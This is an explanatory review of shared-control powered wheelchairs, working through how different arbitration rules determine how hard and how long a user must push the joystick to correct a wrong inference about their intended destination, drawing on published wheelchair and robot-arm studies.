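# How quickly shared-control wheelchairs yield to a user's correction

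## What it means for a wheelchair to yield

A powered wheelchair is a battery-driven chair for people who cannot walk far or push a manual wheelchair. The user usually controls it with a joystick and one or more switches, which select whether the joystick moves the chair itself, the tilt of the seat, the backrest or the footrests (Cowan, Fregly and colleagues, *Recent trends in assistive technology for mobility*, 2012). For driving, one axis of the joystick sets the turn and the other sets forward or reverse speed (Gillham, Pepper and colleagues, *Feature determination from powered wheelchair user joystick input characteristics*, 2018).

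The standard joystick is proportional: the farther the user pushes the stick from its centre, the faster the chair moves. Dicianno (2008), in *Applications of Advanced Control Interface Technology for Individuals with Upper Limb Impairments*, used a model that tilts about 18 degrees before a ring stops it. The stick has a dead zone around its centre, where small pushes have no effect, so a slight tremor in a resting hand doesn't move the chair. Dicianno measured the joystick's working range as 0.9 to 4.3 newtons, roughly the weight of 90 to 440 grams.

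Those forces are small, but driving also takes steady aim, attention and the ability to judge distance. Dicianno estimated that about a quarter of a million people cannot use a powered wheelchair because of impaired movement, sensation or cognition. Loke, Goh and colleagues write in *A Minimal, Deterministic Approach to Shared Control for Safe Powered Wheelchair Driving* that tips, falls and collisions are the main accidents among people who do drive, and clinicians report that drivers have particular trouble steering in confined spaces.

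In a shared-control wheelchair, the motion command comes from both the user's input and the chair's own software. *A new multi-criteria optimization strategy for shared control in wheelchair assisted navigation* (Urdiales, Peula and colleagues, 2011) gives two reasons against letting the software do all the driving: the chair may act against the user's wishes and cause stress, and a user who no longer makes any effort may lose abilities that they still have.

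Software that helps someone reach a destination usually has to estimate the destination first. This step, called intent inference, relies on limited information, namely the user's joystick input and a view of the surroundings. An inference is wrong when the estimate differs from what the user wants, and a corrective input is anything the user then does to make the chair abandon that estimate. The chair has yielded once its motion follows the corrective input. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025), a review that covers assistive robots more widely, links poor inference to frustrating conflicts between user and machine. How long such a conflict lasts, and how hard the user must push to end it, depends largely on arbitration, the rule that combines the user's command with the software's.

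### Four families of arbitration

Linear blending takes a weighted average of the two commands. In the form that Farhadi and colleagues give,

executed command = (1 − α) × user's command + α × chair's command,

where the arbitration weight α is the chair's share, from 0 (full manual control) to 1 (full autonomy). A harder push always moves the result somewhat, as long as α is below 1, but it may not move it far enough.

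In confidence-weighted arbitration, α depends on the software's confidence in its inference. Higher confidence usually brings more assistance, so a mistaken inference is harder to override when confidence is high. The user's correction can outweigh the chair's command, and it can also lower the confidence behind that command.

In optimization-based shared control, the software compares possible commands and picks the one with the lowest total penalty, or the highest probability, given the user's input and the chair's programmed goals. The user therefore has no fixed share of control. How far a push changes the chosen command depends on how heavily the designer penalized departures from the user's command.

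A safeguarding filter passes the user's command unchanged unless it appears unsafe, and then limits or redirects it. Loke and colleagues designed theirs to work without inferring the user's goal, so it cannot mistake one destination for another. It can still interfere with the user's command, for instance if the sensors register a narrow but passable doorway as an obstacle.

Any of these schemes can also have an escape input, a separate action such as a button press that suspends assistance regardless of what the software has inferred. The user then doesn't have to override the assistance with the joystick. However, Cowan and colleagues point out that having to trigger mode changes adds mental load and can be tiring.

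### Two doors

Suppose a corridor ends in two doors, one on the left and one on the right. We can represent the turn command as a number from −1 (full left) to +1 (full right) and ignore forward speed. The software infers that the user wants the left door and commands −1. The user actually wants the right door and can command at most +1.

The required deflection is the smallest steady push on the joystick, as a fraction of full travel, that turns the chair towards the right-hand door. Any push beyond the dead zone is enough when α is 0, and no push is enough when α is 1. The push must do more than cancel the left turn, because a chair that isn't turning drives straight at the wall between the doors. If a scheme's calculated required deflection is above 1, the user cannot correct the chair with the joystick, however long they hold it over.

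When Dicianno recorded eleven regular wheelchair users driving to targets on the floor, their force on the standard joystick averaged 2.0 newtons, and they rarely pushed it to its stop. A scheme that requires full deflection for a correction would take about 4.3 newtons, more than twice that average. A user with little hand strength may not be able to push that hard. The forces were measured, but the comparison with a correction is a calculation.

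Correction time runs from the start of the corrective input until the chair moves as the user wants. Correction effort is deflection multiplied by time or, if the deflection varies, the area under the curve of deflection against time. By this measure, holding the stick at half deflection for two seconds takes the same effort as holding it at full deflection for one. A user with weak muscles may manage only half deflection, and a user who tires quickly may prefer the shorter push, so effort figures should be reported with the required deflection. Dicianno's thesis similarly multiplies force by time to quantify how much drivers overpush a joystick.

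Deflection can't measure effort for some users. A sip-and-puff device, which a person operates by breathing in or out through a tube, often acts as a switch with fixed commands, so a softer sip doesn't produce a smaller turn. For such interfaces, the natural measure of effort is the number of separate inputs the user needs before the chair changes course.

### Where the time goes

Between the chair's first movement towards the wrong door and its first movement towards the right one, five things happen.

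The user has to notice the error. Correction time as defined above starts only with the push, so it excludes this stage, though the chair is already moving. A wheelchair user has one advantage over the operator of a distant robot because, as Urdiales and colleagues observe, the user rides the machine and feels what it does. But the start of a left turn may look like a swerve around an obstacle, and the user may wait to see which it is. The nearest available figure is for a simpler reaction. In Dicianno's trials, an average of 1.17 seconds passed between a beep and the first signal from the standard joystick, with a standard deviation of 0.88 seconds. Those drivers knew that the beep was coming and had no error to detect, which suggests that noticing a wrong inference and reacting to it takes longer.

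The user then moves the stick. If they were already steering, it may have to cross the centre and the whole dead zone before it reaches the required deflection on the other side.

Third, many controllers smooth the joystick signal with a low-pass filter, which suppresses fast changes. Dicianno notes that a filter with a cutoff low enough to remove a slow tremor also delays the signal and may remove deliberate commands.

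The fourth stage is the change of inference, when the software revises its estimate of the user's goal. Software that infers no goal skips this stage. With a linear blend and a fixed α, the wheelchair can turn right while the software still estimates that the user wants the left door, because the user's input outweighs the software's. In other schemes, the software must gather enough evidence against its old estimate before the wheelchair yields. Of the five stages, this one depends most directly on the designer's choice of arbitration, and anyone can calculate how long it takes if the rule is public.

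The chair itself responds last. Ingraham, Zaino and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Joystick Interactions and Movement Patterns of Toddlers With Disabilities*, measured this delay on the Explorer Mini, a small powered device for children aged one to three. With no child aboard, an experimenter held the joystick forward eight times, for one to two seconds each time. The device took 0.33 seconds to start moving, about one second to reach its peak speed, and almost a second to stop after release. These times will differ for an adult chair with a person in it, and the test covered only forward motion, not turns. Still, it separates the machine's own delay from any delay that arbitration adds.

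The two measured delays, 1.17 seconds for the person and 0.33 for the machine, add up to about 1.5 seconds before any motion, with no arbitration and negligible filtering. A chair moving at half a metre per second covers 75 centimetres in that time, most of the width of a doorway. The estimate is rough because the figures come from different people and devices, but it gives an idea of how little room the other stages have to add delay.

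Because of the same delay, a user who corrects with quick taps may get no response even from a chair that follows every command, and could easily blame the assistance. Ingraham and colleagues found that only 48% of the toddlers' joystick interactions moved the device.

### The measures that come closest

Wheelchair researchers rarely measure how long a correction takes. According to Loke and colleagues, most studies report collision counts, completion times and path quality, and make little use of measures taken from the user's input. For example, *CoNav Chair* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared manual, shared and autonomous driving by completion time, path length, smoothness, control percentage and number of collisions. Each of these measures summarizes a whole run, so none of them can single out a two-second struggle at a doorway.

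Collisions are an especially poor guide to how readily a chair yields. A chair may touch nothing while resisting its user all the way to the right-hand door, or while carrying the user smoothly through the left-hand one. Completion time is little better. *Assessment of Joystick control during the performance of powered wheelchair driving tasks* (Sorrento, Archambault and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment without any driving assistance, in which ten experienced users and thirteen unimpaired novices turned a chair through 180 degrees in a small marked area. The novices needed 9.67 joystick movements on average and the experienced users 2.07. The novices took 8.4 seconds and the experienced users 5.8, a difference that was not statistically significant. Times varied widely within each group, and the novices drove at the lowest speed setting, so this result does not show that the groups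 were equally fast. But the novices made nearly five times as many joystick movements while taking less than one and a half times as long.

Two published measures depend more directly on what the user's hand is doing. The first is disagreement, which Loke and colleagues define as the difference, in heading and in magnitude, between the user's command and the command after the assistance has modified it. In the two-door example, disagreement is large for as long as the user pushes right and the chair turns left. Hardware and software alter commands a little even with the assistance off (by about 6 degrees and 11% on their chair), so the measure needs a baseline. It also needs interpretation, because disagreement is high when a chair steers its user away from a wall, which the user may welcome, and falls to zero when the user gives up and lets the chair take the wrong door.

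The other measure is the joystick bout, a period of continuous input that begins when the stick leaves neutral and ends when it returns. Ingraham and colleagues counted a bout as over only after the stick had stayed at neutral for at least 100 milliseconds. Loke and colleagues interpreted fewer bouts as a possible sign of fewer large corrections. That seems reasonable for a driver who nudges the stick and releases it. But a driver who holds the stick hard over for five seconds to counter a persistent left turn produces only one bout, as does a driver who sweeps it from left to right without pausing. Bout counts should therefore be reported with bout duration, and preferably with stick deflection.

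Carlson and Demiris (2008), in *Collaborative control in human wheelchair interaction reduces the need for dexterity*, analysed joystick signals and found that drivers needed fewer corrective movements in precise manoeuvres such as passing through a doorway. "Corrective" here refers to steering adjustments, so the finding does not show what it takes to overturn a wrong inference about which doorway the driver wants.

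Most numbers for that quantity have to come from calculations on the published arbitration rule or from experiments in which people correct a robot arm. A calculation gives the required deflection exactly but leaves out the person. The experiments include a person, but one who is sitting still and can usually wait for the arm to yield.

### When yielding is the mistake

It would be easy to build a chair that yields at once, by letting any push against the assistance cancel it, but that chair would also yield to pushes the user didn't intend. Suppose instead that the user does want the left door, as the chair has inferred, and halfway through the turn a spasm throws their hand to the right. A chair that yields instantly would swing towards the wrong door or into the wall. Yielding to an unintended movement in this way is a false override.

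The people who need assistance most are often the most exposed to false overrides, in which the wheelchair treats an involuntary movement as a correction. *A New Input Device for Spastics Based on Strain Gauge* warns that cramp-like movements on a sensitive control such as a wheelchair joystick can lead to uncontrollable and dangerous situations. Designers therefore often set an override threshold, a size or duration of input beyond which the assistance gives way. Raising the threshold prevents some false overrides but makes every genuine correction slower or harder. A spasm and an urgent correction can look identical at first because both start with a fast, large deflection, so a rule that waits to tell them apart delays the correction.

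A milder version of the conflict exists in the joystick hardware, before any inference. Dicianno also tested a rigid joystick that senses force and has no dead zone. Drivers' first signal came after 0.85 seconds, significantly sooner than the 1.17 seconds with the standard joystick, but the rigid stick also picked up tremor and spastic movements. With a dead zone added in software and the gain raised, the same stick averaged 0.97 seconds, which, with eleven drivers, was not distinguishable from either of the other times.

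How much delay is acceptable depends on the person and the place. A high threshold gives almost no protection to someone with weak but steady hands, and may prevent them from reaching the right door. If the user has frequent spasms, though, a low threshold makes the assistance useless when it is needed. The place matters because a wrong door in an empty corridor means a detour, whereas a false override beside a flight of stairs could cause a fall.

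## Linear blending: how far the joystick must move to outweigh the chair

Ezeh, in *Shared Control for Wheelchair Interfaces*, a doctoral thesis, calls linear blending the most common form of shared control. The formula is simple enough that anyone can work out how hard a user must push. In the two-door example, the chair commands a full left turn (−1), and the user pushes the joystick to the right by a fraction d of its travel. The blended command is then

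turn = (1 − α) × d − α.

The chair turns right only if this is above zero, so d must exceed α / (1 − α), the required deflection.

| Chair's share (α) | Required deflection | Turn at full right deflection | Time to turn right through a given angle, compared with manual driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.8 right | 1.25 times as long |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.4 right | 2.5 times as long |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.2 right | 5 times as long |
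| 0.5 | 1.00 | none (straight ahead) | never |
| 0.7 | 2.33 (impossible) | 0.4 left | never |

These values are all calculated and assume that the chair turns left as sharply as the user can turn right. If the chair turns less sharply, the required deflection shrinks in proportion. For example, if the chair commands half of a full left turn, the user needs a deflection of 0.21 at α = 0.3 and can outweigh the chair at any α below two-thirds.

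Dicianno's force measurements suggest that a deflection of 0.43 takes roughly 2.4 newtons, if the force rises evenly over the joystick's working range. Drivers in that experiment averaged 2.0 newtons, so an average push would reverse the chair's turn only if α were below about 0.24.

A blend with a fixed weight responds to the push at once, but holding the joystick longer doesn't strengthen the response. At α = 0.5, the chair responds no more to full right deflection after ten seconds than after one. At α = 0.3, the user can outweigh the chair, but it swings left again as soon as they ease the joystick below 0.43, unless the software has changed its estimate in the meantime. A full-deflection turn that takes 2.5 times as long as in manual driving also requires 2.5 times the effort.

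A low fixed weight would solve this problem but give little help to someone who steers badly near a door frame, so designers often let the weight vary.

### Weights that rise near obstacles

Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues, in *Comparing shared control approaches for alternative interfaces*, used a weight that depends on distance. Linear blending was the comparison condition in their simulator study, and its weight was

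α = exp(−C × clearance).

Clearance is the distance to the nearest obstacle if the chair makes the movement its planner has chosen, scaled from 0 to 1. It counts as 0 when the distance is under two centimetres, which gives the chair full control. The constant C sets how quickly the chair's share of control falls as clearance increases. Ezeh and colleagues tuned C by trial to give the planner a very high degree of control near obstacles, and did not publish its value.

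With this weight, the required deflection is 1 / (exp(C × clearance) − 1). If C is 2, α is 0.14 at the greatest clearance, and a deflection of 0.16 is enough to reverse the chair's turn. At a clearance of 0.5, α is 0.37 and the user needs a deflection of 0.58. At 0.35 the user needs the stick's full travel, and at 0.2, where α is 0.67, they would need twice that. The clearance below which the user cannot reverse the turn is 0.69 if C is 1 and 0.14 if C is 5.

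So the user loses authority as the chair approaches the doorway. A light push can correct the mistake early on, but a second later even a full push may not be enough. The formula also measures clearance along the planner's movement, not the user's. If the chair is closing in on the frame of the left door, the chair's share of control rises even when the space on the right is open.

The figures above combine the published weight with a planner that keeps aiming for the left door. The simulator's planner instead aimed at a point one metre away in whatever direction the user indicated, so a push to the right also moved the planner's goal to the right.

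Jiang, Warnell and Stone (2021), in *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle*, measured how a similar blend behaves at a doorway. Twenty students drove a simulated wheelchair with a game controller and tried to follow a path drawn on the floor. The software had no information about the path. Without user input, the chair drove straight ahead and avoided obstacles. One of the two systems tested averaged the user's command with the chair's, giving the chair's more weight when the user's looked unsafe.

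This worked well at an unobstructed doorway. Jiang and colleagues then placed two stationary pedestrians near the door and drew a path that turned right just in front of it. The software rated the right turn as unsafe and effectively discarded it. Almost all participants failed to get through on their first attempt and had to reverse 2.29 times on average.

With the second system, the average was 0.12. That system used the same sensors and planner, but the user's steering moved a goal about two metres away, and the planner found a path to it. A push on the joystick therefore always changed where the chair was heading, even when the chair could not safely follow the push directly. The experiment did not include a wrong inference about a door, and it counted reversals rather than measuring correction time. It is still some of the most direct evidence that a safety-dependent weight can make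 a wheelchair user's joystick ineffective, and that clutter alone doesn't explain the failure.

### Weights learned from demonstrations

Distance is a crude guide to how much freedom a driver needs. In *Using Machine Learning to Blend Human and Robot Controls*, Goil, Derry and Argall tried to learn this from human driving. A teacher drove a simulated wheelchair through four kinds of doorway, six times each. The more the turn rates varied between runs, the more control the software could leave to the user, because the variation suggested that the task allowed several ways of driving.

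The software fitted a statistical model to these runs. Given the chair's forward speed and the distances to obstacles on the left, in front and on the right, the model returns σ, a measure of how much turn rates varied in that situation. The user's share of the turn is then

1 − α = exp(−difference / σ),

where the difference is the gap between the user's turn rate and the planner's. A user who agrees with the planner gets almost all the control, and one who disagrees gets less the more they disagree.

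This is awkward for corrections, because a correction is a disagreement. In the two-door example, if σ equals the full turn rate, the chair turns left at 63% of that rate with the joystick centred and at 73% with it held fully to the right. Pushing right increases the disagreement, which cuts the user's share from 37% to 14% and leaves them worse off than if they had let go.

A larger σ helps the user, but turning the chair right against a full left turn requires a σ of about 2.9. Goil and colleagues set σ to three times the standard deviation of the demonstrated turn rates, separately for left and right turns. Rates between zero and the full turn cannot have a standard deviation above half the full rate, so σ cannot exceed about 1.5. By this calculation, no push on the joystick reverses a full left turn, whatever the teacher demonstrated. The user can reverse a gentler turn. If the chair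 turns left at half the full rate and σ is 1.5, a deflection of 0.43 is enough, although even full deflection turns the chair right at only about 5% of the full rate.

Forward speed follows a simpler rule, the average of the user's speed and the planner's. A user who releases the joystick to stop and think therefore keeps rolling at half the planner's speed, and has to pull the stick backwards to halt the chair.

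Goil and colleagues stress-tested the system in simulation with commands hard to the left and hard to the right. The chair followed the user's command at least partly at every stage, though much less when the user steered towards a wall, and it never hit anything. On the way out of the doorway, the learned weight gave the user more control than a distance-based one did. On the approach it gave less, because the demonstrations had not shown the full range of acceptable turns in open space. Goil and colleagues point out that more demonstrations would fix this. But the approach is also where a user would want to change doors, and every test used a single door, which the user had pressed a button to get help with.

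### Does the user always have a way out?

Dragan and Srinivasa's *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (2012) studies a robot arm using the same form of blending as above, with an α that may change from moment to moment. It proves that, except in contrived cases, this blending does not create an inescapable local minimum, a position where the robot stays put regardless of what the user does.

The proof is short. Let u be the movement that the user asks for and p the movement that the software proposes. The robot is stuck if (1 − α) × u + α × p is zero for every possible u. Suppose that some non-zero u makes α equal to zero. Then the robot carries out u in full and moves, so it wasn't stuck. The only alternative is that α is above zero for every non-zero u. In that case, p has to point in exactly the opposite direction to u every time, with exactly the strength that cancels it. Software would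 have to be built as the user's adversary to do this. (The theorem also excepts software that takes full control and then proposes no movement.)

The theorem is correct, but it guarantees less than a wheelchair user needs. At α = 0.7 in the two-door example, the blended turn is 0.3 × d − 0.7. As the user moves the stick from full left to full right, the blended turn goes from −1 to −0.4. The chair responds to every push and is never stuck in the theorem's sense, but it keeps turning left even when the stick is fully right. Even α = 1, which gives the user no influence, satisfies the theorem as long as the software proposes some movement, because the robot then moves.

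The guarantee does not account for a limit on u. If the user could ask for an arbitrarily large movement, they could reach any result they liked at any fixed α below 1. At α = 0.7 they would push to 2.4, but a joystick stops at 1. Dragan and Srinivasa did not have such a stop in mind, because their software tracked the user's body and turned it into a target pose for the arm. To carry the guarantee over to a wheelchair, a designer would have to show that the required deflection stays below 1, and preferably below what the particular user can hold, whenever the inference could be wrong.

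### When the average is worse than either command

In *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, Trautman (2015) objects to the averaging itself, because the weighted average of two safe paths can be unsafe. For example, the user's path through the right-hand door and the chair's path through the left-hand one are both safe, but there is a wall halfway between them. At α = 0.5, a user who corrects with full deflection gets the halfway path.

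Trautman argues that no choice of weights avoids the problem. If the two shares are similar, the blend may be unsafe. If the chair's share is much larger, the chair overrides a user whose own choice was safe. If the user's is much larger, the user is driving almost unaided. His paper contains diagrams and proofs but no experiments, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often. In practice, the chair blends commands many times a second, so a user who sees the wall coming can react. But a user who is already pushing the stick as far as it goes can react only by braking.

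Adding a safety check after the blend answers the objection that blending is unsafe, at least as far as the sensors can be trusted. The software computes the average, tests whether it leads to a collision, and stops or redirects the chair if so. But this doesn't help the user through the right-hand door. If the chair stops in front of the wall, the conflict between the user's command and the software's remains, and if the software redirects the chair, it may well head for the left door again. Jiang and colleagues similarly say that systems that filter or replace unsafe commands limit responsiveness by ignoring the user in some situations.

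Another option is to lower α where the chair could go more than one way. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2021) uses reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and reward, to give the person more control at decision points. These are places where the robot has several options, such as two ways around an obstacle or two candidate goals. The method represents each option as a spread of directions and looks for more than one peak. Two doors at the end of a corridor would be a decision point. The method would make a correction easy before the chair heads for one of the doors. It would presumably help less once the chair is so close to the left door that the software detects only one option.

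### Letting users set the weight

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, concluded from a user study that the right arbitration depends partly on the user. One way to account for this is to let the user adjust α, as Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) did with a robot arm in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*. Their 24 participants used a joystick to steer the arm towards objects on a table, and the software blended their steering with the straight-line direction to the object. The joystick alone set the speed, so the arm stopped when the user let go.

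In the first part of the study, the experimenters chose the value of α without telling the participants. After each pair of grasps, participants judged which one had been assisted more. Most could tell two values of α apart when they differed by 0.2 or more, but not when they differed by 0.1. Participants also rated their sense of agency, the feeling that one's own actions are causing what happens, by responding to statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm."

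Agency ratings fell as α rose. The arm's path also got shorter, so participants tended to feel most in control when their paths were longest, which is the worst performance by that measure (the correlation was 0.52). Ratings were low when the arm's direction differed a lot from the joystick's, and this difference is close to the disagreement measure that Loke and colleagues used on a wheelchair.

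In the second part, participants could adjust α with a dial at any time. Each made eight recorded grasps, four of a tall bottle and four of a golf ball on a tee, for 192 in all. The average α was at or near 0.5 in 54% of these trials and around 1 in about 20%, and participants switched the assistance off in 5%. These results may not show a preference for 0.5, because the dial started there. Still, at that setting a wheelchair user in the two-door example could not turn right.

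The software always knew the correct object, so the participants had no reason to guard against a wrong guess. The study shows how much help people accept from a robot that is always right. They may accept a good deal less from one that sometimes picks the wrong door.

Participants also rarely adjusted the dial during a trial. In two-thirds of the trials the setting never moved, and only 16% included a change large enough for people to notice. Collier and colleagues suspect that operating the dial during the task took too much mental effort. They had told participants that time didn't matter, and the arm waited whenever the joystick was released. A wheelchair user being carried towards the wrong door has less time to reach for a dial and may not have a second hand free to turn it. Collier and colleagues also caution that their findings may not apply to people with disabilities, whose experience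 of agency can differ.

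## An experiment with deliberately wrong predictions

The 2012 paper with the local-minima theorem also reports an experiment in which Dragan and Srinivasa asked eight students to steer a robot arm to an object on a table. In half the trials, they deliberately had the software start with the wrong object. The experiment didn't involve a wheelchair, but it measured how much time a person loses when an inference is wrong, which wheelchair studies rarely measure.

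The robot, HERB, has two seven-jointed arms on a wheeled base. Students commanded the robot's arm with the pose of their own arm. Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee (2013), in *Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces*, report that the students were 18 to 28 years old and knew robots or video games but not this system. They practised a simple pickup three times without assistance.

Each trial had two objects, and the student always had to grasp the farther one. To produce wrong predictions, Dragan and Srinivasa used a crude rule by which the software predicted whichever object was closest to the student's current input. It therefore predicted the nearer object until the student's input came closer to the right one. In the other trials, the experimenters gave the software the right object. They also varied the difficulty by placing the target either within easy reach or at the limit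 of the interface's reach. Each student did every combination of correctness, difficulty and two kinds of assistance once, for 64 trials in all.

### Timid and aggressive assistance

Both kinds of assistance used linear blending, with an arbitration weight that depended on confidence:

confidence = max(0, 1 − d / D).

Here d is the distance to the inferred object, and D is the distance at which confidence reaches zero. If D were 60 centimetres, confidence would be 0 at 60 centimetres or more, 0.5 at 30 centimetres and 1 at the object. Confidence rises as d shrinks because someone who gets close to an object probably wants it. But it also rises when a hand passes the nearer object on its way to the farther one, and in that case the inference is wrong.

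With timid assistance, α rises with confidence and levels off below 1, so the user always keeps some control. With aggressive assistance, the robot takes over completely as soon as confidence passes a threshold.

Suppose the wheelchair in the two-door example applies the same formula to its own distance from the left door, with a D of four metres. Suppose also that the timid α equals the confidence up to a ceiling of 0.4, and that the aggressive function takes over at a confidence of 0.3. (All three values are invented.) Two metres from the left door, confidence is 0.5. The timid chair has an α of 0.4, so the deflection required for a correction is 0.67. The aggressive chair has had full control since it was 2.8 metres away, so no push on the joystick turns it.

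### What the wrong inferences cost

The trials took about 28 seconds on average. Hard tasks took 22.9 seconds longer than easy ones, trials with a wrong inference took 30.1 seconds longer than those with a correct one, and trials with aggressive assistance took 19.4 seconds longer than those with timid assistance. All three differences were statistically significant.

When the robot's prediction was wrong, the students finished sooner with timid assistance than with aggressive assistance, on both easy and hard tasks. When the prediction was right, the two kinds took about the same time on easy tasks, but every student was faster on hard tasks with aggressive assistance.

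Dragan and Srinivasa warn against concluding that timid assistance is better overall, because that would assume a robot that is wrong half the time. They estimate from their data that aggressive assistance is more efficient if the robot is wrong in less than 16% of cases.

That estimate and the published averages are enough for a rough reconstruction of the times behind them:

| Assistance | Right inference | Wrong inference |
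|---|---|---|
| Timid | about 18 seconds | about 19 seconds |
| Aggressive | about 8 seconds | about 67 seconds |

These four times are calculated, not measured, on the assumption that every combination counts equally and that the 16% comes from weighting the times by how often the robot is wrong. Dragan and Srinivasa also adjusted their analysis for each student's skill and practice, so the actual averages may differ somewhat.

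By this reconstruction, aggressive assistance saved about 9 seconds when the robot was right and added about 48 when it was wrong, so it took five right inferences to make up for one mistake. Under timid assistance, a wrong inference added almost no time. Nearly all of the 30.1 seconds came from trials in which the robot was wrong and aggressive.

The 16% break-even error rate also depends on the mix of tasks, half of which were hard. On easy tasks, aggressive assistance saved little or no time even when the robot was right, so a much lower error rate would make it the slower choice. A wheelchair designer using a break-even rate would need to calculate it separately for, say, a wide corridor and a tight doorway.

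The students' preferences mostly followed the times (correlation 0.66). In *Assitive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, a two-page account of the same experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa report that all the students favoured aggressive assistance on hard tasks when the robot was right, and that they clearly preferred timid assistance when it was wrong. On easy tasks when the robot was right, half preferred each kind. Some chose timid assistance there, although it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control.

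Some preferences were stronger than the time differences would suggest, and mistakes seem to have had a lasting effect. Students commented that once they had seen the robot go wrong, they no longer trusted the aggressive mode and couldn't tell from its motion whether it was right. Others followed the robot's motion without realizing that they weren't in control, and felt that it matched their own very well. Such a user would have little reason to start correcting the robot until it did something they clearly didn't want.

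### The self-correcting loop

Dragan and Srinivasa argue that although aggressive assistance is harmful when the robot's prediction is wrong, the user can easily notice and correct the error. When the robot heads for the wrong object, the user quickly moves against it. This lowers the robot's confidence in its prediction, so α falls and the robot follows the user. In this experiment, the inference itself also changed once the student's arm pose was closer to the right object. Dragan and Srinivasa add that software could detect the conflict early, because users move differently when they are fighting the robot.

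The loop worked, but the times suggest it was slow. If the reconstruction is about right, students needed over a minute for a task that took eight seconds when the robot had the right object from the start. The experiment timed only the whole task, so it doesn't show how much of that minute students spent correcting the robot and how much they spent recovering afterward, for example by bringing the arm back around the wrong object.

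The loop also relied on a feature of the interface that a wheelchair lacks. In the two-page account, d was the distance from the *user's* arm pose to the inferred object. A student could always move their own arm away from the wrong object, even while the robot had full control of its arm. As the distance grew, the confidence fell below the threshold and the student regained control.

A wheelchair user has no position separate from the chair's. In the aggressive version of the two-door example, as the chair carries its user towards the left door, d shrinks and confidence rises. Pushing the joystick to the right changes nothing, because α is already 1 and the formula for confidence doesn't include the joystick. The formula that let the students regain control would therefore prevent a wheelchair user from correcting the mistake. To avoid this, confidence must also depend on the joystick, so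 that it falls when the user pushes against the chair's motion.

Users can also make their intentions easier to infer. Dragan and colleagues trained four novices by showing them which object the software had inferred and the probability it assigned to that object. The novices learned to exaggerate their movements to the left or right. On a scale from −1 (confidently wrong inference) to 1 (confidently right), with 0 for an even guess, the average score for their movements rose from 0.19 to 0.27. With four other people and a simulated robot built like a human, it rose from 0.21 to 0.42. Dragan and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the mismatch between the user's body and HERB's, which made exaggerated movements hard to produce. A wheelchair user with a limited range of hand movement might face a similar problem.

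### Current input or the whole path

Inferring the goal from the current input alone made it easy to produce mistakes, but designers wouldn't normally want to do it that way. After the experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa ran the students' recorded movements through a second method that also takes into account where the user came from. It measures how far the user has progressed toward each object, compared with the most direct path.

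Suppose a hand starts 20 centimetres from a cup and 60 from a bottle. A moment later it is 15 centimetres from the cup and 45 from the bottle. The cup is still closer, so the first method infers the cup. But the hand has come 15 centimetres closer to the bottle and only 5 closer to the cup, so the second method infers the bottle.

On the recorded movements, the second method identified the right object for a significantly larger part of the way. In one example, the first method switched to the right object only at the end, and the second switched much earlier. The comparison was unfair to the first method because the target was always the farther object. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that a balanced mix of targets would have raised the first method's success rate by almost 0.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the second method would still have done better.

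Both methods did better on movements recorded under timid assistance. Students moved less precisely when the robot was aggressive, which made it harder to infer what they wanted. This was a second disadvantage of aggressive assistance, since the software needed those movements to detect its mistake.

The whole-path method also has weaknesses. If two goals lie in line with the starting point, a small deviation from that line makes the software favour the farther one. In a corridor with one door behind another, a slight wobble of the joystick could send a chair past the door its user wants.

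This method didn't assist any students, so the comparison shows how early it would have recognized the right object but not how much time it would have saved. People might also have moved differently if the robot had responded sooner. And a method that uses the earlier path may keep relying on old evidence after the user changes their mind, a problem the first method doesn't have.

### What carries over to a wheelchair

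The most useful result for wheelchairs is that when the software can take full control, the harm from a wrong inference may be several times the benefit of a right one. This follows partly from the design of the aggressive function, so it should hold for other machines, though the ratio may differ.

The times measured in this experiment don't apply directly to wheelchairs. Aggressive assistance seems to have added 48 seconds when it was wrong, and a wheelchair moving at half a metre per second would cover 24 metres in that time. In the two-door example, the user would have gone through the left-hand door long before then. The students stood safely apart from the robot and commanded it with their whole arm, whereas a wheelchair user may be able to apply only a few newtons of force. Eight students are also too few to show how much people differ. Dragan and Srinivasa had expected a three-way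 interaction between difficulty, correctness and aggressiveness, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), and they suggest that more participants would strengthen it.

### Later experiments with a robot that is wrong

A more recent experiment used a joystick, which brings it closer to a wheelchair. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, had 18 people use one to grasp an object placed behind and between two others. One of the systems they tested knew only about the two objects in front, so every inference it made was wrong. Its confidence in an object was

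confidence = 0.3 × agreement + 0.7 × exp(−distance),

where agreement is 1 if the user pushes at full strength in the direction of the robot's proposed movement, 0 if they let go, and −1 if they push directly against it. Unlike the 2012 formula, this one lets the joystick lower the confidence before the arm has moved at all. But the effect is limited. When the arm is at the wrong object, confidence is 0.7 with the joystick released, and even a full push in the opposite direction only brings it down to 0.4.

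Belsare and colleagues capped α at 0.8 and believe that participants could succeed only because the robot never had complete control. But the cap can't be the whole explanation, because at α = 0.8 the required deflection for a user pushing directly against an equally fast robot command is four times the joystick's travel. Presumably the participants succeeded because their pushes lowered α, or because the right object lay between the two wrong ones, so they didn't have to push directly against the robot.

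The system did worse than no assistance. Participants rated their frustration at 5.28 out of 7, compared with 1.61 when they controlled the arm unaided, and nobody preferred this system. One participant thought the task was impossible because the robot kept alternating between the two wrong objects. A push could only change the robot's inference from one wrong object to the other. Similarly, if a wheelchair's software failed to detect the right-hand door, a user who managed to correct its prediction of the left door might only cause it to pick another wrong destination.

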